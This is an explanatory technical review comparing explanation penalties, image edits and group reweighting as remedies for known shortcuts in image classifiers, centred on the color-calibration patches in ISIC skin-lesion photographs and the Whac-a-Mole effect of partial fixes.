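# Explanation Penalties, Data Edits and Group Reweighting as Remedies for Known Shortcuts

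## Known shortcuts and the three ways to remove them

An image classifier assigns a label to a picture. Developers train one by adjusting a neural network's parameters until its outputs match the labels on a large set of images, and nothing in that procedure restricts which parts of a picture the network may use. If an incidental detail tends to appear with one of the labels, the network can come to rely on it, and it will then make mistakes on images where the two don't occur together. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a well-known medical case in which a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays based its predictions on markers that differed between hospitals with different pneumonia rates. The misleading detail is commonly called a *shortcut*. Research communities have several names for the problem,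 including spurious correlation, confounding and the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. When the developer already knows what the shortcut is, the remaining task is to stop the classifier from using it.

Much of the research on that task uses photographs of skin. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) runs a public archive of close-up images of skin lesions, and researchers train classifiers on it to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Many of the benign images show a color calibration chart, an elliptical colored patch beside the lesion. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) retrieved 19,298 benign and 2,506 malignant images and counted patches in 8,973 of the benign ones (46%) and none of the malignant ones. The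 patch is the shortcut, and the appearance of the lesion is the *core feature*, which should determine the diagnosis. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) had already used a slightly different download of the same archive to test shortcut removal.

### How average-loss training picks up the patch

Standard training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over the $N$ training images,

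$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, $f$ the network and $\ell$ a measure of error. The literature calls this empirical risk minimization, or ERM.

A simplified classifier shows what this does with the patch. Suppose the score for "malignant" is $w s + g(x)$, where $s$ is 1 if the image has a patch and 0 if not, and $g(x)$ depends only on the lesion. Let $p$ be the resulting probability of malignancy, with $y=1$ for malignant and $y=0$ for benign. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative of the average loss with respect to $w$ is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i(p_i-y_i)$. Only patched images contribute to that sum. They are all benign, so each contributes $p_i$, which is positive, and gradient descent lowers $w$ at every step. Once $w$ is low enough, the patched images have almost no loss, so they contribute almost nothing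 to what the classifier learns about lesions.

A real network has no separate dial for the patch, but the theory points the same way. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, split a network's output into features that training picks up at different speeds: the error along feature $i$ shrinks like $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t$ is time and $\lambda_i$ is the feature's eigenvalue. For linear networks on clustered data, they prove that features belonging to bigger clusters of examples have bigger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner. Those features also keep more influence after training has converged. If the cluster centers are at right angles, a cluster with share $\pi$ of the data and a center at distance $\mu$ from the origin ends up with weight

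$$\frac{\pi\mu}{\bar\sigma^2+\pi\mu^2},$$

where $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average scatter within clusters. With $\mu$ and $\bar\sigma^2$ both equal to 1, a cluster holding 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one holding 10% gets 0.09. With no scatter at all, the two weights would be equal.

The proof does not carry over directly to ISIC, because it assumes that the shortcut dominates most of the training data, and the ISIC patch appears in only 41% of the images. In an experiment more similar to the ISIC case, from the same paper, Lim and colleagues put a small patch in the corner of handwritten digits, mostly on digits of one class, and found that the fastest-learned features of a small nonlinear network focused on the patch. How easily a network can extract a feature matters as well as how often the feature appears. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that networks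 can rely on a feature that is easier to extract even when another one predicts the label better, and that depth makes this worse.

There is also direct evidence for the skin images. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, trained four kinds of network on ISIC data in which half of the benign moles had patches, and the same four on data with no patches. They then gradually blended patches into images of melanoma. For all four kinds, the output of the network trained with patches moved more than eight times as far as that of the network trained without them. The ResNet18 trained with patches ended up, on average, classifying the melanomas as healthy. The sample was small, with ten melanomas and five patches for each.

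### Masks, gradients, groups and agreement

For each image, the *mask* $m$ is an array that is 1 on the pixels of the patch (the *spurious region*) and 0 everywhere else, so an image without a patch has a mask of all zeros. Rieger and colleagues produced the ISIC masks automatically. An algorithm divided each image into segments of similar color, and they kept the segments whose average color was far from a typical Caucasian skin tone. Nauta and colleagues later found that some of these masks did not cover the whole patch, so they enlarged them.

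The *input gradient* is the derivative of the network's output with respect to each input value, $\partial f(x)/\partial x_d$ for pixel $d$. A large value on the patch pixels means a slight change in the patch's color would shift the diagnosis. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the input gradient to explain what a classifier responds to and built the original explanation penalty on it. The gradient is a local measure, so it need not predict the effect of a large change, such as replacing the whole patch with bare skin.

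An *attribution map* scores each part of the image by how much it contributed to the prediction. The input gradient is the simplest one, and other methods trace the output back through the layers of the network. When Rieger and colleagues drew heatmaps for a network with no penalty, the patches showed up as important.

A *group* is the set of images that share both a label and a shortcut value. Four groups are possible in ISIC: 8,973 benign images with a patch, 10,325 benign images without one, 2,506 malignant images without one, and no malignant images with one. *Worst-group accuracy* is the classifier's accuracy on the group it gets wrong most often. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used this measure in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to expose failures that average accuracy hides. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues,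 2023) reports that a standard network on ISIC reaches 96.5% accuracy on patched benign images, 79.6% on malignant images and 55.9% on unpatched benign images, so its worst-group accuracy is 55.9%.

Heo and colleagues and Nauta and colleagues both suspect that the patched lesions are easier to diagnose anyway, so the patch may not explain the whole gap. The bigger problem is that ISIC has no images of malignant lesions next to a patch, so worst-group accuracy leaves out the case in which the shortcut could cause a model to miss a cancer.

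The *agreement rate* $\rho$ is the share of training examples in which the shortcut points to the correct label. If a patch means "benign" and no patch means "malignant", the rule is right on 8,973 + 2,506 of the 21,804 images, which gives $\rho \approx 0.53$. Even with this low average, the patch is a reliable cue, because the rule is right on every image with a patch and on only about one in five without one. At $\rho = 1$, called *perfect confounding*, no training example separates the shortcut from the label. Ross and colleagues created this condition by adding a gray square to images of handwritten digits, with a shade that encoded the digit. Their network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% on test images with random shades.

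### The three remedies

An *explanation penalty* requires the developer to supply a mask for each image, marking where the patch is. It adds a term to the training loss that grows with the attribution inside the mask, so training pushes the network's sensitivity to the patch toward zero.

Changing the data means editing the training images. *Masking* covers the patch with an uninformative fill, *randomization* replaces it with content drawn independently of the label, and *counterfactual augmentation* adds edited copies, such as a malignant lesion with a patch pasted beside it. The developer must supply a mask for each image and a way to edit the image.

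*Group-robust training* changes how much each image counts in training without editing the images. It does this by upweighting, rebalancing or optimizing for the groups on which the network does worst. The developer must label each image for the shortcut, here as "patch" or "no patch".

| Remedy | What it changes | Needed for each training image | Also needed | Situation on ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
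| Explanation penalty | The loss | A mask | A differentiable attribution method and a penalty strength | Masks from color segmentation |
| Data change | The images | A mask | A fill, a source of random content or an editing model | The same masks, plus a model that paints skin over the patch |
| Group reweighting | The weight of each example | A shortcut label | Enough examples in every group | Labels are easy to get, but one group is empty |

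A mask contains more information than a shortcut label. The ISIC masks show where the patches are as well as which images have them, whereas a shortcut label shows only whether an image has a patch. Heo and colleagues therefore concede that their comparison of mask-based methods with a group-robust method is unfair to the group-robust method.

### Why ordinary validation accuracy cannot choose between them

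Developers compare models on a validation set, which consists of labeled images held back from training. They usually draw it at random from the same collection as the training images, so it contains the same shortcut. A model's validation accuracy is a weighted sum over groups, $\sum_g \pi_g a_g$, where $\pi_g$ is the share of group $g$ in the validation set and $a_g$ is the model's accuracy on that group. For malignant lesions beside a patch, $\pi_g$ is zero, so a classifier could label all of them benign without changing its validation accuracy.

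Average accuracy can also hide poor performance on small groups. Sagawa and colleagues pasted photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds, with only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 training images. A standard network had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%.

Nauta and colleagues ran the comparison on skin images, training one network on the original data and another on edited data. To edit the images, they used an inpainting model, which fills a hole in an image with plausible content, to replace each patch with artificial skin. On the ordinary test set, the original network correctly identified 90.2% of the malignant lesions and 75.0% of the benign ones, compared with 86.8% and 77.5% for the network trained on edited data. The second network looks no better overall on these results, and a doctor worried about missed cancers would choose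 the original.

Then the researchers pasted patches beside 361 malignant lesions from the test set. With the patches added, the original network caught 19.1% of the lesions and the repaired one caught 51.2%. The patches flipped 69.5% of the original network's predictions and 33.5% of the repaired network's. This is a *swap test*, which means changing the shortcut in the test images and counting how many predictions change. As a control, the researchers painted artificial skin over the same areas. Predictions barely changed, so the drop came from the patches themselves and not from covering those pixels.

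The repaired network's 33.5% is harder to interpret. The network had never seen a patch in training, and Nauta and colleagues suggest that it may have failed because patches were unfamiliar. A swap test detects any sensitivity to the patch, whether or not the network learned it as a shortcut.

Tuning has the same weakness. If a developer sets the strength of an explanation penalty by ordinary validation accuracy, the best setting may well be zero, because the patch is a valid cue in the validation images. Worst-group accuracy is a better guide when every group has enough members. Delzer and Bender deliberately worked with scarce data and strong shortcuts, and found that their validation sets had too few minority examples to select models reliably.

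### Where the advocates disagree

Penalties and data changes may be more similar than they look. A small change to the patch pixels moves the output by roughly the input gradient times the change, so training on slightly noisy patches should have much the same effect as penalizing the gradient. Heo and colleagues argue that this does not hold for larger changes. A network can have zero gradient at every training image and still respond to the shortcut farther from those images, unless the developer also smooths the whole model heavily.

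The results are also mixed. Rieger and colleagues dismiss data augmentation as often infeasible, because it takes too much computing or the edited images are too hard to make. Heo and colleagues find that training against worst-case changes inside the mask generally beats penalties, and that combining the two usually works better still. Delzer and Bender conclude that methods based on explanations generally beat the alternatives, including group-robust training. But the method that performed most consistently in their tests, counterfactual knowledge distillation, adds edited images to the training set, so its success supports changing the data at least as much as it supports using explanations.

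The remedies also differ in the data they need. Reweighting cannot make up for images that are missing from the dataset, and Heo and colleagues recommend masks for settings where counterexamples are scarce, such as medical imaging. Masks don't work well for shortcuts that don't occupy a separate region of the image. Penzel and Denzler, for example, trained networks on cats and dogs whose fur color correlated with the label, and the fur covers the animal the network is supposed to recognize. Newer image generators may help. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) describes one that edits properties such as age or viewing position without a mask, although it needs labels for those properties.

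Rieger and colleagues assume that the explanation method is truthful when they argue for penalties. But a penalty trains the network to produce a clean attribution map, and if Heo and colleagues are right about gradients, a network can do that while still using the patch. A developer who found the shortcut by looking at attribution maps could then no longer rely on them to check that it was gone.

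## The case for penalizing the explanation

Advocates of explanation penalties accept that the method depends on truthful explanations. Ross and colleagues argue that if an explanation faithfully describes how a model behaves, then training the model to give explanations that match expert knowledge should make its behavior match too. Their motivation is that labels alone often leave a task ambiguous. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) illustrates this with a story about a father on a motorway bridge who points out sports cars to his son. The boy then picks out an old red Beetle, because he thinks all sports cars are red. Seeing more red sports cars would not have corrected him, but being told that color doesn't matter would have. An explanation penalty lets a developer give a model this kind of correction during training.

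### The loss, term by term

Let $y_{nk}$ be the label of image $n$ for class $k$, $\hat y_{nk}$ the predicted probability, and $S_n$ the sum of $\log\hat y_{nk}$ over all the classes. With $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication and $\|\cdot\|^2$ for the sum of squared entries, the loss is

$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n}\big\|\,m_n\odot\nabla_{x_n} S_n\big\|^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\|\theta\|^2 .$$

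The first term is the usual cross-entropy, which Ross and colleagues label "right answers". The last is standard weight decay, which keeps the parameters small. The middle term, "right reasons", is new. It sums the log-probabilities of all the classes, differentiates the sum with respect to each input value, discards everything outside the mask and squares what remains. An image with an empty mask adds nothing to this term, so the developer can annotate only some of the images.

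Summing over all the classes may look odd, since the sum doesn't single out the correct one. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, explain that its gradient measures how much a small change in the input would move the prediction toward or away from complete uncertainty. With two classes this is easy to write out. If $p$ is the probability of malignancy and $z$ is the score behind it (the log-odds), then

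$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\big[\log p+\log(1-p)\big]=(1-2p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_d},\qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial x_d}=p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_d}.$$

At $p=0.99$, the factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.01, so a penalty on the probability would almost disappear on confidently classified images, even if the patch was the source of the confidence. The factor $1-2p$ is $-0.98$ there, so a penalty on the logs still works. This fits Ross and colleagues' report that log-probabilities performed best in practice. But with two classes, the penalty on the summed logs is zero at $p=0.5$, however sensitive the network is to the patch.

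In the simplified skin classifier with score $ws+g(x)$, a confidently classified image with a patch adds roughly $\lambda_1 w^2$ to the loss. Cross-entropy pushes $w$ down less and less as $p$ approaches zero, while the penalty pulls $w$ back toward zero more strongly as $|w|$ grows.

Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the cross-entropy and the penalty are roughly equal in magnitude, which in most of their experiments meant a value of 1,000. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference. The rule doesn't rely on validation accuracy, which the shortcut distorts. If $\lambda_1$ is far too large, the cross-entropy has almost no effect on training and the network's predictions become random guesses. Ross also found, on a simple two-dimensional problem with a penalty on the whole gradient, that an oversized penalty led the network to set its gradient to zero in certain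 places, usually near the edges of the training data.

### Why the penalty only shrinks gradients

A developer could instead mark the core feature and train the network to have large gradients there. Ross and colleagues decided against this because the gradient on a relevant input should often be small. For example, darkening one pixel of an obvious melanoma should barely change the prediction. Nobody knows in advance how large the gradient on the core feature should be, whereas the target for the patch is zero.

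Later experiments support the choice. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) compares the penalty with HINT, which rewards attribution on the object. One test used pictures of clothing with a gray square in a corner. The square's shade indicated the label in training but was random in the test set. A standard network reached 58.3% test accuracy, HINT 58.2% and the penalty 89.4%. A network can respond to the garment, as HINT requires, and still use the square. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) describes a further problem in medical images. A box drawn around a lesion also contains healthy tissue, so a network that had to fill the box with attribution would learn to use the healthy tissue too.

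Still, shrinking gradients removes a model's reliance on one shortcut but doesn't teach it which features to use instead. When *Typology* penalized reliance on the colored patches in skin images, the attribution maps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, a possible second shortcut that nobody had masked.

### What the second differentiation costs

Ordinary training differentiates the loss once, with respect to the parameters. The penalty contains a derivative with respect to the pixels, so training has to differentiate that derivative with respect to the parameters. Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun introduced this technique, double backpropagation, in 1992 to make networks less sensitive to their inputs in general. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) describes it as ordinary backpropagation through a network twice as deep, because the original backward pass becomes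 part of the new forward pass.

In the *Typology* experiments on handwritten digits, standard training took 96 seconds, training with an edited copy of every image took 178 seconds, and training with the penalty took 492 seconds. Memory can be a bigger obstacle than time. Rieger and colleagues report that penalizing gradients requires more than twice the memory of normal training, and on the ISIC skin images they had to cut the batch size to 16. The classifier then performed worse with the gradient penalty than with no penalty. They conclude that penalizing gradients impedes the learning of relevant features, but memory limits also kept them from trying a wider range of settings, so poor tuning may partly explain the result. Their own penalty uses an attribution method that needs only a forward pass through the network.

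*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) approximates the gradient with less computation by comparing the loss on an image with the loss on a copy shifted slightly in the direction of the gradient. This made it possible to penalize the gradient over whole images on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with only 50% more training time than usual. Limiting the shift to the mask would give a similar penalty for known shortcuts that also takes less computation. It would also mean evaluating the network on slightly edited images, so the method would differ less from changing the data.

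### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues first tested whether a penalty could make a network choose one valid rule over another. They generated 5-by-5-pixel images in four colors. In one class, the four corners were always the same color and the three middle pixels of the top row were all different colors. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule was enough to classify every image, and a small network learned the corner rule every time they trained it.

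When they penalized the gradients on the corners, the network switched to the top-row rule. This took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if they made sure that every minibatch (the small set of images behind each training update) contained some. This probably helped because, with 50 annotated images among roughly 20,000, about half of randomly drawn batches of 256 would contain none, and the penalty would have no effect on those updates.

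No training image separated the two rules, so reweighting would have had no images to upweight in favor of one rule over the other. But both rules also held in the test images, so the experiment shows control over what the network learns, not protection against a misleading feature.

Decoy MNIST tests that protection. It adds a 4-by-4-pixel gray square to a randomly chosen corner of each image in MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits. In training, the square for digit $y$ had the shade $255-25y$, from white for 0 to nearly black for 9. Masking and penalizing the squares raised test accuracy from 55% to about 96%, the level that the same network reaches on ordinary MNIST. Because the shades in the test set were random, the gain is evidence about the network's behavior that doesn't depend on trusting an attribution map.

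They got a similar result without images. They joined four measurements of iris flowers to thirty measurements from a breast cancer dataset, so that either set could predict the label. Average test accuracy was 92%, but it fell to 81% when they removed the iris measurements from the test data. When they penalized those four features, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the test data included them.

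Other researchers have repeated the digit result. The *Typology* reports that the penalty raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 78.9% to 98.8%, the same accuracy it had without the squares. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes a variant with a square in each corner, where feedback on only 189 training images brought accuracy to within 1.7 points of the original.

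These conditions are favorable, though, because the squares are small, they never cover anything the network needs, and the masks are exact. The newest broad comparison, *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026), is less encouraging. It found that attribution penalties raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points, while training on the object alone raised it by up to 4.8.

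### Reasons for leaving the image alone

If the developer already has a mask, covering or replacing the region it marks seems simpler than penalizing a gradient. Ross and colleagues give three reasons for preferring the penalty, some more convincing than others.

**The penalty needs no editing rule.** Changing the region requires deciding what to put there, and the right choice depends on the domain. This hardly matters for Decoy MNIST, where a random shade of gray will do. In the *Typology* tests, adding copies with randomized squares gave 98.9%, as good as the penalty. The argument is stronger for skin photographs, where Nauta and colleagues needed an inpainting model to replace the patches. A bad edit can also do harm. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves that in a linear model with noiseless data and another shortcut left unedited, a single edit that alters the core feature but keeps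 the old label can produce a classifier that uses only the remaining shortcut. The penalty avoids that risk, but it controls only the response to very small changes, which may not be the ones that matter in use.

**Relevance varies by example.** A pixel position that falls on a patch in one photograph may fall on the lesion in another, so it shouldn't be marked irrelevant for the whole dataset. This is a good reason not to delete a feature everywhere, but it doesn't rule out editing the images, since an editor can use a separate mask for each one, just as the penalty does.

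**Masks may be imprecise.** Ross and colleagues prefer a soft penalty to complete removal because even masks drawn by people contain mistakes. The *Typology* experiments tested this by supplying masks that covered only half of each square:

| Gain in test accuracy over standard training | Full mask | Half mask |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, penalty | 19.9 points | 19.6 points |
| Digits, edited copies | 20.0 points | 6.7 points |
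| Clothing, penalty | 31.1 points | 24.2 points |
| Clothing, edited copies | 29.4 points | 3.4 points |

Edited copies did badly because half of the square remained and its shade still indicated the label. The penalty's success is more surprising, since the network could have used the unmasked half. The penalty may have worked because a convolutional network applies the same filters across the image, which makes it hard to ignore one half of a uniform square while responding to the other.

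The advantage probably does not extend to masks that are too large. If a mask covers part of the lesion, the penalty discourages the network from using the lesion, and *From Attribution to Action* (2025) reports that poor masks make predictions worse, both in experiments and in theory.

In practice, the number of masks may matter more than their precision. On these datasets the penalty needed only a few dozen annotated images, while edited copies needed considerably more. An edited copy changes one example and leaves the shortcut in all the others, whereas the penalty acts on parameters that the network uses for every image. The network also recovered when the researchers switched the penalty on after 50 epochs (passes through the data) of ordinary training, although its accuracy first dropped sharply.

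### Finding other models without masks

Ross and colleagues also have a method for developers with no masks, which they call find-another-explanation. They train a network without a penalty and compute its input gradients on the training images. In each image they mark every input value whose gradient is at least a fraction $c$ of the largest one. With $c=0.67$, this usually selects 2–5% of the values. They then use those marks as masks to train a second network, which has to find a different basis for its predictions. Each further round adds the new marks to the old ones:

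$$m^{(0)}=0,\qquad m^{(t+1)}=m^{(t)}\cup M_c\big[\nabla_x f(x;\theta_t)\big],$$

where $\theta_t$ are the parameters of the network trained with masks $m^{(t)}$, and $M_c$ is the marking step. The process stops when accuracy falls or the explanations no longer change, and an expert chooses among the resulting models.

On the small color images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had no valid rule left and did no better than guessing. On Decoy MNIST, one extra round recovered the baseline accuracy, although some later networks went back to using the squares. The procedure doesn't identify which model is right, but a developer who knows the shortcut and has no masks could choose between the models with a swap test on a few images.

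The method can fail when the first network uses all the predictive features at once. In Ross's example, either of two input features separates the classes perfectly, but the first network tends to draw a diagonal boundary that depends on both. The procedure then marks both and leaves the next network nothing to use. Ross solves this by training two networks together and penalizing the squared cosine similarity of their input gradients, which is zero when the gradients are at right angles. One network then learns to use the first feature and the other the second. Ross also applies this version to a learned internal representation, where it separates the size of a square from the color of its background.

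## The case for changing the inputs

An explanation penalty leaves the shortcut in the training images and penalizes the network for responding to it. Editing the images can instead stop the patch from predicting the diagnosis, so that relying on it no longer helps the network fit the training data. This approach doesn't require an attribution method, but it is hard to break the link between patch and diagnosis without disturbing the lesion.

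### Cropping the region out

The simplest edit is to cut the spurious region out of every image, in both training and use. If a hospital prints its tag in the margin of its X-rays, the developer can trim the margin. The classifier then never receives the tag, so a swap test on that region would find no changed predictions. Neither an explanation penalty nor training on edited copies can guarantee this result.

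Cropping suffices if the region contains nothing the diagnosis needs, the developer can find it in new images without a hand-drawn mask, and the crop looks the same whatever the label. Decoy MNIST meets these conditions because the gray squares always sit in a corner and the digits rarely reach that far, so blanking all four corners of every image would remove the shortcut. The ISIC patches are harder to remove. Their position varies, so a clinic would need a patch detector, and cropping only the images with patches would give many benign lesions a different framing from the malignant ones. Cropping also leaves other signs of where an image came from, such as the contrast of a particular scanner.

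Removing the patches only from the training images avoids the need for a detector, but patches will then be unfamiliar to the network when it is used, as they were to Nauta and colleagues' repaired network.

### Four kinds of edit

Let $\hat x$ be the new content for the spurious region. With the mask $m$ from before, the edited image is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\hat x .$$

Three common edits differ only in where $\hat x$ comes from. A fourth leaves the shortcut unchanged and changes the core feature, so the label has to change too.

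| Edit | What changes | Label | Example with a skin image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant fill | The region gets one fixed value | Kept | A gray ellipse covers the patch |
| Random fill | The region gets noise or shuffled pixels | Kept | Colored noise covers the patch |
| Swap | The region gets content from another image | Kept | Bare skin from another photograph covers the patch |
| Core change | The core feature gets new content | Changed | A malignant lesion replaces the benign one beside the patch |

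The core change is the only one of the four that can put a malignant lesion next to an existing patch, the combination missing from ISIC. It isn't always possible. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) point out in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* that nobody can turn a picture of a runway into a picture of a street by adding or removing a few objects.

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) introduced CAIPI, an early method for editing examples without changing their labels. CAIPI shows a person the explanation for a prediction, and the person marks the parts that should not have mattered. It then adds copies of the example with those parts randomized, set to another value or replaced with parts from other examples of the same class. The method works with any classifier, including those without gradients to penalize. According to *Leveraging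 Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), its drawback is the extra space needed to store the copies. Researchers still use it. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) describes adding one, three or five altered copies of each of five selected images per round.

In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) compared many ways of filling removed image regions on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes where the background is the shortcut. They altered the background for label-keeping edits, while for label-changing edits they removed the object, filled the hole and trained the network to give the original class a low probability. They tested on ordinary photographs and on composites that placed each object on a background from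 another class.

| Edited images added to training | Accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Accuracy, conflicting backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 47.5% |
| Object replaced by gray | 82.4% | 48.8% |
| Object replaced by tiles of background | 81.9% | 45.9% |
| Object replaced by inpainting | 80.5% | 50.0% |
| Background replaced by noise | 83.2% | 53.0% |
| Background pixels shuffled | 83.5% | 53.3% |

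Changing the background helped more than removing the object, but part of that gain did not come from reducing reliance on the shortcut. Shuffling improved accuracy even on ordinary backgrounds, where the shortcut is useful, and Chang and colleagues suggest that the extra pictures of each object taught the network more about objects. They also measured reliance on the background directly, by how much the probability of a class rose when they put an object on that class's background. The rise was 10.1 percentage points after standard training, 9.2 after shuffling and 7.4 after inpainting over the object. Shuffling may have reduced the reliance so little because the pixels keep their colors, so a blue sky stays blue.

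### Why independent content removes the incentive

Write $C$ for the core content of an image, $Y$ for its label and $R'$ for the new content of the spurious region. If the developer draws $R'$ independently of both $C$ and $Y$, then

$$P(Y\mid C,R')=P(Y\mid C).$$

The lowest average cross-entropy that any classifier can reach is therefore the same with the region as without it. In the simplified skin classifier with score $ws+g(x)$, once patches appear independently of the lesion and its diagnosis, patched images include malignant lesions at the usual rate instead of all being benign. If $g(x)$ gives accurate probabilities, the errors on patched images average out to zero at $w=0$, so training does not move $w$ away from zero.

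Plumb and colleagues illustrate the same point with counts. A standard network trained on a large photo collection detected tennis rackets in 86.6% of the racket pictures that included a person and only 41.2% of those that didn't. Suppose a simplified dataset of 200 images has 90 with both a racket and a person, 90 with neither, 10 with only a racket and 10 with only a person. SPIRE, their augmentation method, aims to make a racket equally likely with or without a person, here by adding edited images until each group has 90. An older method removes one of the two objects at random from each image, which produces groups of 90, 110, 55 and 55. The person is still a clue, because a racket appears in 62% of the images with a person and 33% of those without.

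Several popular edits do not make the shortcut independent of the label. When CAIPI takes replacement content from the same class, a benign image gets its new patch from another benign image, so the patch still predicts "benign". A gray ellipse that covers the patch predicts the label just as well if it appears only on benign images. Chang and colleagues propose swapping in backgrounds only from other classes while keeping the original images in training. With nine equally common classes, the background would then match the object in half of the training images, whereas independence requires one in nine.

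*Counterfactual Generative Networks* (2021) describes a way to generate images whose factors are independent of one another. A generator draws a class for each factor at random and combines the factors into an image, and the classifier has to predict the class of just one of them. The paper compares this to domain randomization in robotics, where developers vary every irrelevant attribute of a simulator. The method needs a generator that can control each factor separately.

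Making the shortcut independent of the label also requires editing every image. If the developer randomizes a two-valued shortcut in a share $q$ of the images, its rate of agreement with the label falls only from $\rho$ to $(1-q)\rho+q/2$. Editing half of the images lowers a 90% agreement rate to 70%, so the shortcut still predicts the label well enough to be worth using.

### What happens when some shortcuts remain

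A developer may know about only some of the shortcuts in a dataset. Alavi works out the consequences in a linear model with two equally common labels. Each input has one core feature, which points to the correct label with probability $p$, and several shortcuts, where shortcut $j$ points to the correct label with probability $\rho_j$. The features are independent given the label.

Bayes' rule then lets the classifier add up the evidence. A feature that is right with probability $u$ contributes

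$$\lambda(u)=\log\frac{u}{1-u}$$

to the log-odds of the label it points to. Logistic regression with unlimited data learns exactly these weights. Randomizing a shortcut makes it right half of the time, and $\lambda(\tfrac12)=0$, so its weight vanishes and the other weights stay the same.

Let $U$ be the set of shortcuts that the developer has not randomized. Consider a group of examples in which the core feature is right and the shortcuts in a set $F$ point to the wrong label. The classifier gets this group right if and only if the margin

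$$M(F)=\lambda(p)+\sum_{j\in U,\;j\notin F}\lambda(\rho_j)-\sum_{j\in U,\;j\in F}\lambda(\rho_j)$$

is positive. For noiseless data, where gradient descent gradually approaches the separating boundary with the widest margin, Alavi proves the same additive rule with squared feature magnitudes in place of the log-odds.

Suppose the core feature is right 70% of the time and each of two shortcuts 80% of the time. Their log-odds are 0.85, 1.39 and 1.39, which gives these margins:

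| Shortcuts that point the wrong way | Nothing randomized | Shortcut 2 randomized | Both randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.62 | 2.23 | 0.85 |
| Shortcut 1 | 0.85 | −0.54 | 0.85 |
| Shortcut 2 | 0.85 | 2.23 | 0.85 |
| Both | −1.93 | −0.54 | 0.85 |

With nothing randomized, the classifier is right on the group where only shortcut 1 misleads, because shortcut 2 cancels out shortcut 1, leaving the core feature to determine the prediction. Randomizing shortcut 2 removes this offset, and the classifier gets the whole group wrong. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect. In general, randomizing a helpful shortcut $j$ makes the classifier start misclassifying a group when the group's original margin is positive but no larger than $\lambda(\rho_j)$.

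The worst group can't lose support in this way, because every remaining shortcut already favors the wrong label there. Its margin is $\lambda(p)-\sum_{j\in U}\lambda(\rho_j)$, and randomizing each shortcut removes one subtracted term. In the example, the margin rises from −1.93 to −0.54 and then to 0.85. The group's accuracy stays at zero until the last step, so a developer who stopped after one edit would see another group's accuracy collapse with no gain in the worst group's.

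Making a model more robust also lowers its accuracy on data that resemble the training set, where the shortcuts help predict the label. In this example, overall accuracy on such data falls from 86.4% to 80% and then to 70%.

A developer only has to randomize enough shortcuts for the core feature to outweigh the remaining ones combined. A core feature that is right 90% of the time has log-odds of 2.20, so it can outweigh one shortcut that is right 80% of the time (1.39) but not two (2.77). Randomizing the strongest shortcuts first keeps the number of edits to a minimum.

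### Edits that damage the core feature

An edit can also change the content that determines the label. An inpainting model might smooth away the irregular border of a melanoma, for instance, and leave a harmless-looking mole with the label "malignant". If a share $\delta$ of the edits reverses the core feature while keeping the label, the core feature's apparent reliability drops from $p$ to $p(1-\delta)+(1-p)\delta$. Alavi shows that the classifier still gets every group right as long as

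$$\delta<\frac{p-\sigma(R)}{2p-1},\qquad R=\sum_{j\in U}\lambda(\rho_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds back into a probability.

If a core feature is right 90% of the time and the developer has randomized every shortcut, then $R=0$ and the tolerance is 50%. If one shortcut that is right 80% of the time remains, the tolerance falls to 12.5%, because at that error rate the core feature also appears to be right only 80% of the time. With two such shortcuts left, even perfect edits would not be enough.

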